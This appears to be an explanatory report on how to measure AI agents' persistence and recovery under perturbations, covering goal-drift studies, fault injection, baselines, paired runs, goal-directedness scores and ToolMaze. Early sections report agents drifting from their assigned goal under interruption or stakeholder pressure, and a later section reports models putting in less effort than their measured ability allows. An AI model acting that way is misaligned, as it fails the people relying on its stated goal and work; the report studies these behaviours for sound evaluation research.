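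The walls were there from the start, like the spheres in Weihing and Eivazi's experiment, so these curves show the effect of task difficulty. An experimenter could use the same grids to test recovery by adding the walls partway through.

### Time spent on another goal

The dose can also be a length of time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, the tendency of an agent to move away from the goal it was given. They put four language models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The lasting goal was to keep emissions low, but the instructions told the agent to pursue profit first, until the fund met a target, and then return to the emissions goal. The experimenters set the length of the profit phase, up to 64 trading steps, by controlling when the fund met the target. The agents faced no obstacles, so the experiment tests whether an agent resumes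 a goal after a long interruption, not whether it finds another way to reach a goal when blocked.

The rest of the design stayed the same at every length. Each agent entered the second phase with more than 95% of its portfolio in profit-oriented stocks, and Arike and colleagues scored the next ten steps. They ran each condition with 20 random seeds. Their first drift score compared the share of the budget invested in low-emission stocks with the share in a baseline run, where the agent pursued low emissions from the start. If the share was 80% in the baseline and 60% after the profit phase, drift was 0.2. A second score measured failure to sell the profit-oriented stocks.

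Drift grew with the length of the profit phase, but the amount varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for new investments never rose above zero in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although the model was sometimes slow to sell.

The scoring could give a positive drift score to an agent that has not drifted. Arike and colleagues set negative differences to zero in each pair of runs before averaging. If an agent's investments vary at random, runs above the baseline count as zero and runs below it count as drift, so the average is positive. The long series of zero scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that this made little difference for that model, but it may have mattered for models whose investments varied more.

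A longer phase also puts more text between the agent and its instructions and gives it more examples of itself pursuing profit. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They first replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and drift was much lower on nearly every measure. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these replies. So the agents seem to have drifted more because they copied the pattern of their own earlier behaviour than because of their distance from the instructions. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

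Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. In one test, the agent faced 30 steps of news items and stakeholder messages meant to make it abandon its goal. All the newer models stayed at or near zero drift, but GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, did not. They also repeated the goal switch with the two goals exchanged, using first phases of 16 or 32 steps and 10 seeds. Most of the newer models drifted little after the switch, except Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with and without extended reasoning).

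The results were worse when the newer models took over from an agent that had already drifted. GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and ten steps of the second, and each newer model then continued from GPT-4o-mini's history. After a 16-step first phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. After a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 did. The longer history was harder to recover from, but two lengths are too few to draw a curve.

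Most of the models that failed had recognized the right goal. They put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited. An agent might do that because it interprets the instructions as covering only new money. Menon and colleagues tested this explanation in the version with stakeholder pressure, and GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once the prompt stated that the budget included existing holdings. Their main experiments already used that wording, though, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain all the failures there.

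### Changes that happen without a perturbation

In the drift experiments, the inherited history came from another agent's run. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) instead had GPT-4o-mini continue a text for 30 steps, with each output added to the transcript it read at the next step. Kaplanski inserted a measured amount of text into this transcript, and also measured how often the model changed course with no insertion. The model had no task to complete, so the study is more useful as a guide to measurement than as evidence about goals.

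The inserted text ranged from 5 to 400 tokens, and up to 3,000 in a later series. Kaplanski grouped the runs' outputs into clusters by similarity and recorded whether a disturbed run ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same prompt. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, because the model samples its words at random. Kaplanski subtracted this baseline rate from the results.

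When the inserted text fitted the conversation, the share of runs that differed from their twins rose with the dose and levelled off near 67%. It passed 50% at about 40 tokens (36, 41 or 52, depending on the statistical method). That share includes the 35% of runs that differ anyway, so 40 tokens did not redirect half of the runs. Subtracting the 35% leaves a maximum effect of about 32 percentage points, at 400 tokens. Off-topic text had almost no effect at any dose.

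Subtracting a floor of 35% limits the corrected figure to 65 points, however strong the perturbation is. The corrected figure of 32 points at the largest dose is about half of that maximum. This suggests that the dose redirected about half of the runs that would otherwise have matched their twins, assuming that no insertion caused a run to match its twin when it would otherwise have diverged.

The floor must also use the same definition of a switch as the score. Kaplanski sometimes defines a switch as a run ending in a different cluster from its twin, but the formal definitions describe it as a run ending in a different cluster from the one it occupied before the insertion. The 35% figure is the right floor for the first definition. For the second, the floor should be the rate at which undisturbed runs leave their own earlier cluster.

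Kaplanski then counted only the runs that jumped to a new cluster at the insertion and were still in that cluster at the end. Their share stayed near 16% at every dose from 5 to 400 tokens. The loop kept only the last 12,000 characters of the transcript, so the inserted text usually dropped out within 10 to 15 steps, which probably explains the plateau.

When the loop kept its whole transcript, the share of lasting changes reached 51% at 1,500 tokens, fell to 32% at 2,000 and rose to 41% at 3,000. Kaplanski suspected that the dip arose because the larger doses strung several different texts together, but repeating a single text produced nearly the same dip. Running the loops for another 50 steps mostly removed it, giving shares of 53%, 46% and 46%, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. A looser count, of all runs that ended outside their original cluster, showed no dip and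 levelled off at 75 to 80%. The dip therefore came largely from when and how Kaplanski scored the runs.

In another version of the loop, each output replaced the transcript instead of extending it. Almost any insertion appeared to redirect the run, because the inserted text became the whole transcript and so changed the run's cluster before the model wrote anything more. When Kaplanski showed the model the text without letting it replace the transcript, only 12 to 32% of runs switched clusters.

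## Success after a perturbation compared with the undisturbed task

In the invented parcel example, the agent delivers 60 of 100 parcels when the wall adds 8 steps and 90 of 100 when there is no wall. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a retention of 0.67. Subtracting gives another measure:

absolute drop = baseline success rate − success rate under perturbation

The drop here is 30 percentage points. A weaker agent, also invented, delivers 60 parcels without the wall and 40 with it.

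| Agent (invented) | No wall | Wall adds 8 steps | Drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel agent | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 0.67 |
| Weaker agent | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.67 |

The success rates under perturbation, 60% for the parcel agent and 40% for the weaker one, are the figures to use when choosing an agent for a building where walls keep appearing. The drop in success rate shows how many deliveries are lost to the wall, 30 in every 100 for the parcel agent and 20 for the weaker one. Retention is the share of its usual successes that an agent keeps. It is the better figure for comparing persistence between agents of different skill, because an agent that rarely succeeds can only show a small drop.

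If we count failures instead, the parcel agent's quadruple, from 10 to 40, while the weaker agent's rise by half, from 40 to 60. These calculations give different impressions, but all of them are correct. Researchers should therefore publish the success rates with and without the perturbation, so readers can do their own calculations.

### Floors and ceilings

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time undisturbed can't drop by more than 10 points, however badly it copes. Guessing also limits the drop, because an agent that gives up on a task with four possible answers and guesses still scores 25%. If its baseline was 50%, its retention (the success rate after the perturbation divided by the baseline) would be 0.5. Subtracting 25 percentage points from both rates before dividing gives a retention of zero, which better reflects that the agent had stopped trying.

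Two agents that both score 100% undisturbed may differ greatly in how much ability they have to spare, and the baseline can't show this difference. An experimenter can also create a ceiling by accident. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller and applied perturbations only to eight layouts that the model had already solved. The baseline was therefore 8 out of 8, and the count could not rise. Over the official 50 episodes of the same task, the controller succeeded 42 times. If every layout had an 84% chance of success, eight fresh runs with no perturbation would average fewer than seven successes. A harmless perturbation would therefore appear to reduce the count by about one.

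### Equal baselines, unequal losses

Xu and colleagues divided each drop in score in AgentPerturb by the model's undisturbed score, so that weak models wouldn't look robust just because their scores had little room to fall. They used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which consists of long workflows in real software.

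Each perturbation edited one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. The edit removed needed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error. Four inputs and three types of edit give the twelve kinds of perturbation, so each of the ten models ran 300 perturbed episodes and 25 undisturbed ones on each benchmark. A separate language model checked that each edit changed only one input, kept the goal the same and left a way to succeed.

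APEX-Agents' own grader gives partial credit, while Toolathlon's only passes or fails a run. When an edit removed essential information, Xu and colleagues gave the agent a way to ask a simulated user for it.

| Model and benchmark | Undisturbed score | Perturbed score | Drop (points) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, APEX-Agents | 81.0 | 68.2 | 12.8 | 15.8% |
| Hunyuan-3-High, APEX-Agents | 64.0 | 54.1 | 9.9 | 15.5% |
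| Qwen3.8-Max, APEX-Agents | 64.0 | 36.4 | 27.6 | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, APEX-Agents | 88.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 46.6% |
| Kimi-K3, APEX-Agents | 40.0 | 39.0 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| Ten-model average, APEX-Agents | 70.3 | 55.0 | 15.3 | 21.8% |
| Ten-model average, Toolathlon | 25.0 | 18.4 | 6.6 | 26.4% |

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the undisturbed task, but under perturbation Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest undisturbed score of the ten models, and its score fell by nearly half. So a model's undisturbed score poorly predicts its performance under perturbation.

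Like the two invented agents, Claude Opus 5 and Hunyuan-3-High have nearly the same retention but different drops. The choice between drop and retention also changes which benchmark looks more vulnerable, because APEX-Agents scores fell by more points but Toolathlon scores fell by a larger share.

Kimi-K3's very small loss is harder to interpret, because its baseline of 40.0 was the lowest on APEX-Agents and it may have been succeeding mainly on tasks that perturbations have little effect on. Retention doesn't correct for this, because each model's baseline successes come from a different set of tasks.

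Low baselines also make retention unstable. On Toolathlon the order of the two matched models reversed, with Hunyuan-3-High losing 48.1% and Qwen3.8-Max 40.8%. Hunyuan-3-High's baseline there was only four successes in 25 tasks. Its loss would have been 58% with five baseline successes and 31% with three, so one fewer success would have put its loss below Qwen3.8-Max's.

Xu and colleagues also selected their Toolathlon tasks, keeping the 25 of the benchmark's 79 tasks for which the undisturbed run and all twelve perturbed runs finished within their computing budget. If perturbations sent agents into long loops on some of the other tasks, this selection would have removed the worst cases.

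Under perturbation, Hunyuan-3-High also used more tokens in its successful runs and achieved 44% fewer successes per million tokens overall. Its successful runs used the most tokens when the tool descriptions contained errors. Rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 points across 19 perturbed runs, whereas removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points, also across 19. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a false description causes no error message, and the agent can keep guessing at how the tool works. These groups are small and contain different tasks. The comparison of tokens per success also involves different sets of runs, because a perturbation changes which runs succeed.

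### Runs that never meet the perturbation

An agent can keep its score because it recovered from a perturbation or because the perturbation never affected it. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools. The program could return errors, delay replies or corrupt results. They ran 25 tasks three times with each combination of two gpt-oss model sizes and three agent frameworks, which made 450 runs with faults switched on. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them, a loss of 60%.

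In 55 of the 450 runs, no fault ever fired. Leaving those runs out raised the loss to 67%.

As in Kraishan's experiment, though, the agents' own choices partly determined which runs met a fault. In 29 of the 55 runs that didn't, the agent made no tool call. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. In the other 26, the program had selected an intermittent fault that happened not to fire. The two groups of runs also differed even without faults, since the fault-free counterparts of the 55 scored 7.61 on average, compared with 8.15 for the counterparts of runs that met a fault. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) warns more generally that exposure comes after the experimenter has assigned the fault, so a comparison restricted to exposed runs can't establish what caused the difference.

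This bias arises in the parcel example if, at every dose, 10 of the 100 invented runs get lost before reaching the wall's location and fail. Excluding them at d = 8 leaves 60 successes in 90 runs, or 67%. Dividing this by the full baseline of 90% gives a retention of 0.74, which is too high because the baseline still includes its own 10 lost runs. Excluding those too makes the baseline 90 out of 90 and brings retention back to 0.67.

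Experimenters can avoid this problem by waiting until the agent is about to make the targeted tool call before deciding at random whether the call will fail. Runs that never reach that point are not assigned to either group, so the comparison is fair, but the result applies only to runs that do reach it.

After an experiment, the experimenter can divide the average drop across all assigned runs by the share of runs that encountered a fault. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, this gives 4.85 points divided by 0.88, or about 5.5 points. The drop among the runs that encountered a fault was 5.4 points, so selection made little difference to the average. The correction assumes that a fault has no effect on a run that never encounters it.

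The number of faults met is also a poor measure of dose. When Iannillo and colleagues used it, scores rose by 0.06 points with each additional fault, an increase that could easily be chance. Most faults were permanent and began with the first tool call, so the damage was done at once, and an agent that kept working met more faults because it made more calls. Runs averaged 8.6 faults in one framework and 1.8 in another.

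*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) injects a fault into each tool call with a default probability of 20%, so the expected number of faults again depends on how many calls the agent makes. In its published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail about one time in ten. An agent would see an error in only about 2% of its calls. It would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one error in 10 calls and a 65% chance in 50 calls. A high score at the 20% setting may mostly reflect faults that the retries resolved before the agent saw an error.

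### Pairs of disturbed and undisturbed runs

Most of the studies above run the agent on the same task with and without the perturbation. Pairing runs this way keeps differences in task difficulty from affecting the comparison and shows how much of a gap between two agents exists without the perturbation. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, the larger gpt-oss model completed 91.1% of runs under faults and the smaller one 95.6%. Without faults, they completed 96.9% and 99.1%, so about half of the gap was present without the perturbation. The remainder was small enough to be due to chance.

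A pair of perturbed and undisturbed runs is useful only if the two match up to the perturbation. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a study of household robot tasks, compares fingerprints of the simulator's state in both runs before the perturbation. It also restores the same controller version and random-number state, so that both runs draw the same random choices.

Experimenters who use a commercial language model usually can't control it that closely, so two identical runs may end differently. The invented parcel agent succeeds 90% of the time without a wall. If each run's result is independent, then on average 9 of every 100 pairs of undisturbed runs will show a success followed by a failure, and another 9 the reverse. If each pair instead contains an undisturbed run and a run at d = 8, the agent will succeed only without the wall in 36 of every 100 pairs, and only with it in 6. The difference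 of 30 matches the true drop in the success rate, in percentage points. Someone who looked only at the 36 apparent losses would attribute them all to the wall, although 9 would be expected without it.

A study needs pairs in which neither run has a perturbation, because identical runs can disagree. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, repeated 500 software-repair tasks ten times with each of several agents. The overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical repetitions, even at a temperature of 0, which is supposed to remove random word choice. Results on individual tasks were much less stable. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so more than a third of the tasks had mixed results.

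Disagreement between runs also varies with the kind of work. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents examined simulated data for evidence that investment returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data reached different conclusions in 12, 15 or 20% of cases, depending on the model. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports much steadier behaviour. Undisturbed runs, repeated five times on 20 tasks, usually followed the same sequence of steps, and the average difference was about 5% on a normalized scale.

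Xu and colleagues ran each AgentPerturb episode only once, at the provider's default temperature. They attribute any difference within a pair to the perturbation, but that claim is too strong without pairs of undisturbed runs for comparison. Variation between runs should affect the averages over 300 episodes less than the individual cases, though each baseline rests on only 25 undisturbed runs. They also inspected 30 pairs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded undisturbed and failed under perturbation. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. Some of these failures might have happened without the perturbation. The 13 in which the agent carried a corrupted value into its later work are the most likely to have been caused by it.

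When the perturbation is a change of wording, a harmless rewording is a useful extra control. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 short tasks that each required a correct tool call. Over ten repetitions at temperature 0, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks changed result at least once. Four harmless rewordings barely changed the average scores, but they did change which tasks passed. The published spreads imply that two wordings gave different results in 0.3% to 4.4% of matched runs.

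Chen and colleagues estimate that rewording produces 11 to 58 times as much variation as repetition. This ratio seems exaggerated because they measured the variation from rewording in single results but the variation from repetition in averages over 150 tasks, which vary about twelve times less than single results do.

Experiments also need a control for the equipment that introduces the perturbation. Iannillo and colleagues ran every task with their fault program installed but inactive, and also without it. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 18 differences they tested was statistically significant, although one came very close.

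### Branching a run to test a recovery step

The closest possible comparison is between two copies of one run. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such copies to test whether a recovery step helps. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, did household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. A quarter of the way through the task, the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the simulation, altered one observation but left the simulated house unchanged.

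The agent saw the correct observation (clean), one from an earlier moment (stale), or a message that the observation was unavailable (missing). After 0, 1, 2 or 4 further actions, Xiao and colleagues split the run into two copies. One continued unchanged. In the other, the harness performed a refresh, an extra "look" action that showed the agent the current state of the room. The refresh was a rescue if only the refreshed copy succeeded, and a harm if only the other copy succeeded. The average effect of the refresh is the rescue rate minus the harm rate.

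On 75 test tasks, the copies without a refresh also show how much each kind of observation hurt:

| Observation the agent received | Success without refresh | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.3% | (baseline) |
| Stale by one action | 68.0% | 0.84 |
| Stale by two actions | 60.0% | 0.74 |
| Missing | 72.0% | 0.89 |

Older information reduced success more, as expected from a larger perturbation. Missing information reduced it less than outdated information did, presumably because the message made the problem obvious.

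In a separate set of 106 tasks, an immediate refresh after an observation that was two actions out of date produced 17 rescues and 10 harms. The net gain was seven tasks, or 6.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 16.0). Comparing only the two success rates would show this gain but not that 27 outcomes changed. After a clean observation, the refresh produced 2 rescues and 6 harms, so an unnecessary recovery step can apparently make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed.

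Xiao and colleagues first analysed only the 93 of these tasks that the agent had completed when undisturbed. In that group, the refresh lowered success after clean observations by 6.5 points. It couldn't have raised success, because selecting these tasks guaranteed that every continued copy had succeeded. The robot test had the same ceiling. Including the 13 tasks that the agent had failed reduced the loss to 3.8 points. In a further 100 tasks, the refresh didn't change success after clean observations and raised it by 4 points after stale ones, but the difference between the two could be chance.

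The graded delay had no clear effect. Among the 93 tasks, the refresh did better after stale observations than after clean ones by 14.0, 18.3, 15.1 and 14.0 points at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 4 actions. If waiting made recovery harder, delays of up to four actions were too short to show it.

The refresh may not have worked only by correcting the agent's information. On 67 other tasks, Xiao and colleagues tried a refresh that performed the "look" action but hid the result. With stale observations and a delay of four actions, the full refresh raised success by 13.4 points and the hidden-result version raised it by 10.5. The hidden-result version also rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued. Interrupting a failing run may give it another chance, but the kind of interruption seems to matter, since asking the agent to replan raised success by only 1.5 points.

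Xiao and colleagues then trained a simple rule to decide when to refresh. Across 300 episodes (the 75 test tasks under four kinds of observation), it raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%, turning 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. A simpler rule, which refreshed whenever something looked wrong, did so about as often and gained 2 points. The difference between the two rules could be due to chance.

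The harness triggered and performed the refresh, so these results measure how well an agent uses help and provide little evidence about whether it would have recovered alone. But an experimenter could copy the parcel runs after step 4 and count the tasks lost and gained in the same way. Xiao and colleagues needed only one run per copy because their model always chose its most likely next word. If a model samples its words, each copy needs several continuations.

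### Success relative to ability

Baseline runs test only the original route, so retention can't separate persistence from the ability to find a detour. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used a different comparison. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal" and calculate it as

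goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

A score of 0 means the model does no better than it would by choosing actions at random. A score of 1 means it does as well as its measured capabilities allow, though its performance may still be poor. A score above 1 means the experimenter has underestimated those capabilities.

Everitt and colleagues measured the capabilities with subtasks in Blocksworld, a simulated world of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. A separate subtask recorded the model's errors when it only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and always chose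 the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. They used this agent's average tower height as the score the model would get if it fully used its ability.

Three other tasks used the same approach. One required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Another required it to build those towers as well, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The third combined measuring, planning and building.

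The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to 1. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

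In one extra test, which resembles a perturbation, the model had to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell down when it reached a certain height, and the researchers observed whether the model rebuilt it. The models ranked in roughly the same order as on the main tasks, except for the Gemini models. Because the model could rebuild the tower the same way, the test measures whether it tries again, not whether it finds a different route to the goal.

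To apply the correction to rerouting, the experimenter must separately test whether the agent can find the detour when asked to. Arghal and colleagues similarly test an agent's capabilities before they perturb its environment. In the parcel example, the experimenter would place the agent where it stood after step 4, with the wall already there and the same 40-step limit, and tell it to find a way round to room A.

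Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the parcel agent succeeds in 75 of 100 such tests at d = 8 and the weaker agent in 42. An agent moving at random would almost never reach room A within 40 steps, so the random score is close to zero. The parcel agent's 60 successes in the original experiment are 80% of what its ability allows, and the weaker agent's 40 are 95%. Their retention was identical, but the weaker agent failed mostly because it couldn't find or follow the detour, while the parcel agent missed about 15 deliveries in 100 that it seems to have been capable of.

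Those 15 deliveries are not necessarily due to a lack of motivation. In the direct test, the agent is told that it has to find a way round the wall, but during the original task it has to notice the wall, remember where it was going and realize that it needs a new plan. An agent that is bad at noticing walls would score low on this measure however much it wanted to deliver the parcel. One could treat noticing as an ability and add a subtask for it, but the same question would then arise about knowing when to look.

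A model may also not try its hardest on the subtasks used to measure its ability, which would make its ability look too low and its goal-directedness too high. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume small subtasks need less goal-directedness than long tasks. They also assume that the model understands how the subtasks fit together, since otherwise a lack of planning ability would look like a lack of effort. They checked that the longer text of the full tasks didn't explain the lower performance, and found in the logs that models nearly always had the right general approach.

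Some of the evidence suggests a lack of effort. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But encouragement may also make a model reason for longer, which can make it more capable. Even with encouragement, Gemini 2.0 Flash performed well below the level its measured abilities allowed.

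Models may also be pursuing other goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early might be following that training, but it would still score as less goal-directed towards the tower.

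## Steps, tokens and time needed to recover

In the invented parcel example, 60 of the 100 runs with an 8-step detour reach room A. Suppose that those 60 take a median of 20 steps after the wall appears. The shortest possible remaining route is 14 steps. In successful baseline runs, the agent takes a median of 7 steps from the same point, one more than the minimum of 6. These invented figures support several descriptions of the same recovery:

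| Comparison (invented) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to baseline | 20 / 7 | 2.9 |
| Extra steps over baseline | 20 − 7 | 13 |
| Ratio to the best reroute | 20 / 14 | 1.4 |
| Excess over the best reroute | 20 − 14 | 6 |

Most of the ratio of 2.9 comes from the wall rather than from inefficient recovery. A perfect agent would take 14 steps instead of 6, a ratio of 2.3, and with the 16-step detour its ratio would be 3.7. The excess over the best reroute leaves out the steps the wall forces, and here it is 6 steps. The agent wastes about one step even without a wall, so recovery accounts for about 5 of the 6.

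The 13 extra steps matter to someone waiting for the parcel, but researchers studying how well the agent recovers should use the excess and report the baseline waste next to it.

### When the clock starts and stops

In the parcel example, the recovery count starts when the wall appears, which the experimenter knows exactly. But if the agent can't see the wall from a distance, it may take three more steps before bumping into it. Starting the count at first contact excludes those steps, which seems fair because the agent couldn't have reacted earlier.

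Counting from first detection leaves out more of the recovery. If an agent reads a false price on its third tool call, notices the mistake on its twelfth and corrects it on its fourteenth, its recovery takes 11 calls from contact but only 2 from detection. The shorter figure measures the repair but omits the nine calls the agent took to notice the mistake. Runs in which the agent never notices have no starting time, so counting from detection excludes some of the worst runs. The experimenter also has to judge when the agent noticed, and Kraishan's judge model classified the agent as having reported a problem in about a quarter of runs that had no fault.

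It's best to record all three times so that a reader can separate slow noticing from slow repair. The minimum has to be calculated from whichever starting time the experimenter chooses, because an agent that has walked up to the wall may be farther from room A by the best route than it was when the wall appeared.

Measurement can stop when the agent returns to effective progress or when it reaches the outcome. Stopping at progress excludes later, unrelated difficulties, but it requires a rule for what counts as progress. Distance to the target is a bad rule for detours like the one around Levin's fence. A single step along a shortest remaining route is also weak evidence of progress, because a lost agent will sometimes take one by luck. Stopping at the outcome requires no such rule, but the measurement then includes the rest of the task.

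### Steps, tokens, time and money

Steps are easy to count, and the experimenter can compare the count directly with the number of extra steps the perturbation forces. But the count doesn't reflect how much work the agent does in each step. An agent may use one step to read a file and another to write a 500-line program, and some agents make several tool calls in a single step.

Token counts capture some of that difference, especially when a model reasons at length before it acts. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tools whose names gave no clue to what they did. When some of the names changed partway through, Claude Sonnet 5 took 29% more actions than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the later tasks, but wrote 3.5 times as many tokens per solved task.

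Less reasoning may not save tokens. In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 13,274 tokens per solved task at its low reasoning setting and 9,741 at medium. Toh and colleagues included tokens from failed episodes in these figures, and the low setting produced more failures.

A token count also depends on whether the experimenter includes the text the model reads. Many agents reread the whole transcript at every step. Suppose each step of the parcel run adds 500 tokens to the transcript. Over the 20 steps after the wall, the agent reads 145,000 tokens, compared with 28,000 over the 7 steps of a baseline run. That is 2.9 times as many steps but 5.2 times as many tokens read.

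Wall-clock time matters most to a user with a deadline, and it includes waiting, which steps and tokens leave out. In one of the ScrambleToolBench conditions, tools timed out at random, and those timeouts didn't count towards the agent's limit of 100 actions per task, though a user would still have had to wait for them. But wall-clock time varies with the load on the provider's servers, so two identical recoveries may take different amounts of time.

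The dollar cost of a recovery combines the charges for reading, writing and tool use into one figure, which is convenient for a buyer. But prices change, and providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, so the figure soon becomes hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports the number of steps and tokens.

### ToolMaze

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built ToolMaze to measure recovery from tool faults when the experimenter knows every valid way to complete the task. They wrote 270 simulated tools and used language models to combine them into 400 tasks, 100 at each of four levels:

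- **C1** is a straight chain of tool calls with no alternatives.
- **C2** includes a step that the agent can do in another way, with a single substitute tool or by replacing one tool with several.
- **C3** includes alternatives that each consist of several tools, so the agent has to switch to a different sequence.
- **C4** combines several such choices in a longer task, with 11 calls on average instead of 5 to 7.

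Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults, giving 2,000 runs per model and prompt. A temporary fault affects only the first call to the tool.

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible (an error message) | P1: the agent can retry | P2: the agent must switch tools or stop |
| Hidden (wrong data in the right format) | P3: the agent must notice, then retry | P4: the agent must notice, then switch or stop |

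The hidden faults are meant to be detectable by common sense. For example, a tool might return a negative price, or a record that was updated before it was created. In tasks with alternative tools, the fault affects whichever one the agent chooses first and leaves the others working, so the agent can't avoid the fault by a lucky choice.

Zhu and colleagues report three scores:

success rate = successful runs / all runs

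recovery rate = runs that met the fault and recovered / runs that met the fault

recovery cost = sum of the costs of runs that met the fault / all runs

For a successful run, the cost is

1 − c\* / max(c, c\*)

where c is the number of tool calls from the first faulty response to completion, and c\* is the smallest number possible. A failed run costs 1. The clock therefore starts at first contact and stops at the outcome.

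Nine models each ran with a standard prompt and with one that warned of possible tool failures and suggested how to respond. Each run had a limit of 25 steps. The table gives success rates for three of the models, averaged over the four levels.

| Model and prompt | No fault | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
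| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, standard | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warned | 68.0% | 71.3% | 46.8% | 25.5% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

Agents recovered much less often from hidden faults than from visible ones. With the warning, the average recovery rate across all nine models was 81% for visible temporary faults and about 28% for hidden temporary faults. For permanent faults, it was 38% when visible and about 18% when hidden. The warning raised every model's combined score, by 1.5 to 20.8 points, so part of the problem seems to be that agents don't check tool results unless told to.

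Zhu and colleagues also conclude that recovery improves more slowly with model size than ordinary task success does. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in undisturbed success but only 4.88 points in recovery rate. This is weak evidence about size, because the six models come from four different developers. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, belong to one family and performed almost identically with the standard prompt, despite differing about elevenfold in size. Their undisturbed success was 41.5% and 42.0%, and their average recovery rates were 29.5% and 29.6%.

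### What the ToolMaze scores combine

The recovery cost combines extra steps and failed runs in one number. A parcel run that takes 20 steps when 14 would be enough scores 1 − 14/20 = 0.30, and any failed run scores 1. If all 60 successful runs at d = 8 took exactly 20 steps, the recovery cost would be (60 × 0.30 + 40 × 1) / 100 = 0.58. An agent that delivered only 42 of 100 parcels, but always by the shortest route, would also score 0.58.

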